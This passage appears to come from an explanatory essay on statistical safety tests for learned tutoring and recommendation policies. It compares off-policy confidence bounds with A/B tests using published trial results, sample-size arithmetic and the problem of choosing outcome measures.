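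An earlier trial also found its most promising results among weaker students. Brunskill and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, used a story to teach children aged about 9 to 12 the concept of volume. A program chose whether the story's AI guide gave a hint, asked a guiding question, encouraged the child or just smiled. The program kept learning during the first study. For a second study, with a more diverse group of children, the researchers trained a fixed policy to imitate the program's average behaviour in the first study.

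Neither project put its policy through a high-confidence safety test. Chung and colleagues' algorithm follows the sequence with the best simulated result. Brunskill and colleagues compared 108 combinations of training settings and chose the one with the highest average importance-weighted estimate. The published results still show roughly what a safety test would have concluded afterwards:

| Trial | Students analysed | Average gain over comparison group | Approximate 95% lower bound |
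|---|---|---|---|
| Python in Taipei | 770 | 0.15 standard deviations | +0.03 |
| Volume, first study | 326 | 0.40 points out of 8 | +0.08 |
| Volume, second study | 35 | 0.92 points out of 8 | −0.26 |

The largest estimated gain in the volume studies would fail the test because it is based on only 35 children. The first volume study would pass narrowly, although Brunskill and colleagues found no significant difference using a test that compares the ranks of children's gains instead of the averages. A school would have to choose between these tests before seeing the data. Passing would also prove little about reinforcement learning, because the comparison group had no story or guide and started with slightly higher scores, which left less room to improve.

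The results for weaker students are even less certain. Children who began with 0 to 2 points out of 8 gained about 2 points with the guide in both studies, but the first study had only 41 such children and the second had 7. In the second study, their advantage over the comparison group was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

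In Taipei, a limit protecting a fifth of the students would rely on data from about 154 people. If they gained as much as everyone else, the lower bound on their gain would be about −0.11 standard deviations, so the test could not rule out a loss. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gain of 0.15 standard deviations in such a group, the test would need about 1,100 of its members, and therefore a course of 5,500 students.

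The analysis of 770 students also excludes 277 others who enrolled. Some had dropped out, some were flagged for cheating and others weren't directly comparable. Chung and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between the two groups. This check matters because a tutor could raise the average exam score by driving away students who would have done badly.

### Small classes and late exams

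Most tutoring experiments are far smaller than the one in Taipei. Chung and colleagues cite a review of studies of ChatGPT in education in which the typical group had 35 to 37 students and about 70% of the studies that measured learning lasted eight weeks or less. With 36 students in each group, the margin for a one-sided 95% bound is about 0.39 standard deviations, so a tutor as good as the one in Taipei would nearly always fail the test.

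Some real gains are smaller than 0.15. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where Khan Academy's chatbot tutor raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A test would need about 5,000 students to have an 80% chance of confirming a gain of 0.07, and more if it assigned whole groups together, as the Tennessee trial did.

The measure matters as much as the number of students. Schmucker and colleagues compared the effects of different kinds of help on three outcomes: whether the student answered the question correctly on the second attempt, an estimate of the student's ability based on the whole practice session, and whether the student completed the session by reaching ten correct answers. The table gives their averages for 1,336 biology questions. Its last column is the number of students who would have to receive each kind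 of help for a 5% test to confirm, four times out of five, that the best beats the worst:

| Outcome | Gap between best and worst help | Variance | Students needed per kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt correct | 0.230 | 0.221 | 52 |
| Ability estimate | 0.302 | 3.621 | 490 |
| Session completed | 0.042 | 0.084 | 590 |

A second attempt comes straight after the help, so little else can influence it. A measure taken at the end of the session is noisier, because by then the student has answered many other questions and received other help.

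Even these figures are probably too low for the later outcomes. The biology data contained about 420 uses of each kind of help, and each question had about six kinds. If all six were equally good, chance alone would produce gaps of about 0.23 in estimated ability and 0.035 in completed sessions, which are most of the gaps in the table. Consistent with this, a standard test across the six courses found differences in second attempts for 71% of questions, but differences in ability or completion for only 11%, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

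An exam at the end of a five-month course comes even later and is even noisier. A school that wants to protect exam results may get one useful check a year, and by then it may be teaching different students.

### Choosing hints for a million students

The courses that Schmucker and colleagues studied have enough students to overcome much of this noise. The researchers collected 23.8 million records of the program giving randomly chosen help after a wrong answer. Because the program picked each kind of help with a known probability, the records have no hidden confounding. The researchers used these records to choose the best help for each of 10,210 questions. An earlier project on another platform averaged only 6.5 uses of each kind of help, and its learned policy did barely better than choosing at random.

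For most questions, the records could not show which help was best for the whole session. The training algorithm therefore used a t-test to choose between two objectives. It chose the help with the best combined score (40% second attempt, 60% ability) if that help was significantly better on that score than the help with the best second-attempt rate. Otherwise, it chose the help with the best second-attempt rate. This is a sensible use of a statistical test, but not a safety test, because it does not compare the new policy with the old one.

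That comparison came in a live experiment with 166,000 practice sessions, in which the learned policy competed with random choice:

| Course | Second attempt correct, random → learned | Session completed, random → learned |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 67.6% → 71.2% |
| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 44.1% → 47.6% |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 50.9% → 53.5% |
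| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 47.5% → 48.6% |

Every measure improved over random choice, which is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline is a policy that always shows a relevant paragraph from the lesson. On the recorded data, the learned policy beat it by about 6 percentage points on second attempts, but by only 0.3 points on completed sessions.

In physics, adding a second measure can change the result of the safety test. With about 3,800 sessions for each policy, the 95% lower bound on the improvement in second attempts is about 2.7 points, so the new policy easily passes on that measure. The bound for completed sessions is −0.8 points. The test would therefore return No Solution Found if the designer required that completion not fall at all, but it would return the new policy if the designer allowed a fall of 1 point.

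Schmucker and colleagues also looked for students who would have been better off with different help from the one that was best on average. Personalising the choice significantly improved second attempts for three of about 7,500 kinds of help, and ability for one. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that the best help on average serves some students badly. But the researchers looked at features such as past performance and response time, not at first language or disability. And when a hint's overall effect is already hard to measure, failing to find a difference between students is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers also note that most of the questions test recall, and that personal differences may matter more for questions that need deeper understanding.

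### When a new ranking may take over

Search engines and recommenders have more data than any tutor, and the logs arrive within hours. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, by Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, presents a learner that uses this to replace its own policy without a separate experiment:

1. The deployed policy, which starts as the baseline, answers a request, and the program records the action, its probability and the reward.
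2. The program uses that record to improve a second policy that no user sees yet.
3. It computes a lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the deployed one, using the empirical Bernstein formula.
4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the new policy takes over and collects the next records.

The new policy then tries actions that the baseline rarely or never chose, so later versions can learn from the results. To avoid rereading the whole log after every click, the program keeps a running total for each pair of request and action, adding each reward divided by the probability with which the action was chosen. To estimate how well any new policy would do, it multiplies each total by that policy's probability of choosing that action for that request, then adds up the results.

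The researchers tested the method in simulation on three classification problems and three collections of search queries. For the queries, they weakened the baseline by training it on 0.1% of the available data, and they simulated users' clicks on the results. The learner's performance never fell below the baseline's. With moderately reliable clicks, it did as well as a learner that experiments without restrictions.

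When clicks were nearly random, with a 40% chance of a click on an irrelevant result and a 60% chance on the most relevant one, the unrestrained learner fell below the baseline on one collection and the cautious learner did not. On the other two collections, the unrestrained learner improved safely, while the cautious one never deployed anything.

The confidence bounds themselves did not prevent any harm in these experiments. The researchers also ran a version that compares plain averages, and it was never unsafe either. On the classification problems with accurate rewards, it gained more, because it did not have to wait. These are the total rewards above the baseline's:

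| Data set | With bounds, 10,000 rounds | Without bounds, 10,000 rounds | With bounds, 1 million rounds | Without bounds, 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 1,721 | 2,087 | 337,578 | 341,920 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1,083 | 1,936 | 540,070 | 564,201 |
| RCV1 | 573 | 947 | 282,127 | 322,481 |

This is a fair point against using strict bounds everywhere, but the baselines were so poor that almost anything the program learned was an improvement. A mature recommender is harder to beat, and many candidates will be slightly worse than it. A program that compares plain averages after every click would very probably deploy such a candidate at a moment when its average was higher by chance.

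The ranking experiments also made the generous assumption that the learner knows the true chance that a user looks at each position in a list, which the simulation supplied. People mostly look at the top, so a document in tenth place gets few clicks even if it is excellent. The learner corrects for this by dividing a document's clicks by the chance that a user looked at its position. Suppose a tenth-place document gets 2 clicks per 100 searches. If 10% of users look that far, it appeals to 20% of those who see it, and if only 5% do, it appeals to 40%. A real search engine has to estimate this chance, and more traffic will not correct a wrong estimate.

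### Would an ordinary A/B test be enough?

Most websites already have a simpler method, the A/B test, in which the site randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old, then compares the results. The comparison doesn't need importance weights, recorded probabilities or assumptions about which positions people look at. An A/B test can also evaluate an action that nobody has tried before, such as a newly written hint, which no analysis of old records can do.

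An A/B test can also need far less data. In the advertising simulation by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, the program needed 2 million visitors before a 95% lower bound showed that a policy with 12% more clicks was better than the old one. If clicks are rare and independent, an A/B test with about 11,000 visitors for each version would have an 80% chance of confirming the same difference. The comparison slightly favors the A/B test because the 2 million comes from an exact bound and the 11,000 from an approximate one, but most of the gap in visitor numbers comes from the weights on long episodes.

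Critics of A/B tests point out that the tests expose people to the bad version. On this website, that would do little harm, since 11,000 visitors would produce about 100 fewer clicks if the new policy were 12% worse instead of 12% better. In tutoring, the harm depends on the outcome. A weak hint does little damage, but with a worse problem sequence, 385 students in Taipei would have lost part of a five-month course.

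A/B tests are also slow when there are many candidates. The text-message study in *SNPL* had 2,949 candidate policies. Testing that many advertising policies on 11,000 visitors each would take 32 million visitors, or more than three months for a site with 300,000 visitors a day. Correcting for the number of tests would roughly quadruple both figures. A single set of old records can be used to evaluate all the policies at once, as long as the logging policy took the relevant actions often enough.

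Sending more users to whichever version is ahead can speed up a live test and spare people the worse version. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* examines how this affects the measurement, and Schmucker and colleagues cite it as a warning that such methods can produce more false discoveries than an ordinary experiment. A version that scores poorly at first by chance gets few further users, so its score may never recover.

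The result of an A/B test can also go out of date. In SPIN's simulated recommender, users' interest in each product rose and fell, so a version that won in March could lose in June. But old records go out of date too, usually sooner, because the site collected them earlier. An A/B test at least compares both versions in the same weeks, so a holiday affects both.

Large sites have enough visitors to keep the comparison running. If the advertising site kept 5% of its 300,000 daily visitors on the old policy, each day's data would confirm a 12% lead about 99% of the time, and its operators would soon notice if the lead disappeared. They would need confidence bounds that remain valid when the data are checked daily.

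Small groups are a problem for both methods. If 1% of visitors use a screen reader, a test with 11,000 visitors for each version includes about 110 screen reader users in each. To give that group the same protection as visitors overall, the site would need 1.1 million visitors for each version, which is too many for a small live test.

### Combining old records with a live test

Off-policy evaluation and A/B testing fit together better than the argument between their supporters suggests. An A/B test with a confidence bound and a rule fixed in advance is a safety test, just one in which the candidate supplies its own data. The old records are most useful for deciding which candidate deserves that test:

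1. The program estimates every candidate's performance from the records and rejects those that look harmful on any named group or measure.
2. It gives the best remaining candidate a small share of users and stops at once if a bound shows harm.
3. If the lower bound on the live data is good enough, the candidate takes over, and a few percent of users stay on the old policy for later comparisons.

Schmucker and colleagues followed much of this sequence. They used records to choose among more than 43,000 kinds of help, then tested one combined policy live. They chose by estimated average rather than by a confidence bound, but the lack of a bound matters less when a live test follows.

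Their live test also measured the effect of using the learned policy throughout a session, which the analysis of the old records had not. In the records, the learned choice for a biology question raised the share of completed sessions from 82.0% to 82.7%, but the rest of the help in those sessions was random. In live use, the increase was 3.6 percentage points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the analysis of the records left out sessions with fewer than five questions. Estimating the effect of the full policy from the records would require sessions in which every random choice happened to match it. With six kinds of help and about four wrong answers per session, only about one random session in 1,300 would match.

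A live result can also expose a mistake in the evaluation. If the candidate's live performance falls well outside the interval predicted from the records, the recorded probabilities may be wrong or the users may have changed. Either would be a reason to distrust the predictions for the next candidate.

For a recommender with heavy traffic, an A/B test is usually the better final test, and off-policy bounds are mainly useful for screening. Relying on old records alone is easier to justify when a live failure would have serious consequences, as with a whole course or a medicine, but those cases also have the fewest records.

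### Are clicks worth protecting?

Jagerman and colleagues trained their rankers on clicks but evaluated them using human ratings of each document's relevance, because they considered clicks uninformative about true quality. Rankers got more credit for placing relevant documents near the top. A company that runs its safety test on clicks lacks this check, so its guarantee would hold just as well for a policy that gets clicks with misleading headlines.

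Watching time, the reward in the KuaiRec video data, is closer to what people value but still differs from it. Tutoring has the same problem, even though everyone agrees that the goal is learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, found that students with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately. A safety test based on the number of questions attempted would probably have rejected the AI, while one based on accuracy would have approved it. The researchers also tested students one week later, which is a better measure of learning than either.

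In the biology course, the best policy for second attempts was not the best for ability. Schmucker and colleagues compared policies on the 178 questions where the kind of help clearly affected the ability estimate:

| Policy trained for | Second attempt correct | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempts | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Combined score | 63.7% | 0.332 |

A paragraph that nearly gives away the answer helps with the current question, while a hint about a word's meaning may help with later ones. The combined score worked well here, but with these weights a policy could offset a drop of 6 percentage points in second attempts by raising the ability estimate by 0.04. A designer who rejects that trade-off needs a separate limit on second attempts, like the limits on cost and lost users in the text-message study.

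The measure most worth protecting is often the slowest and noisiest, such as an exam result or whether a subscriber stays for a year. Schmucker and colleagues found that, for the average question, training on second attempts raised students' ability estimates more reliably than training on ability itself, because the second-attempt data were much less noisy. This supports using the quick measure to search for a candidate, but not in the safety test, because the two measures are only weakly correlated (0.27) and a guarantee about second attempts does not cover ability.
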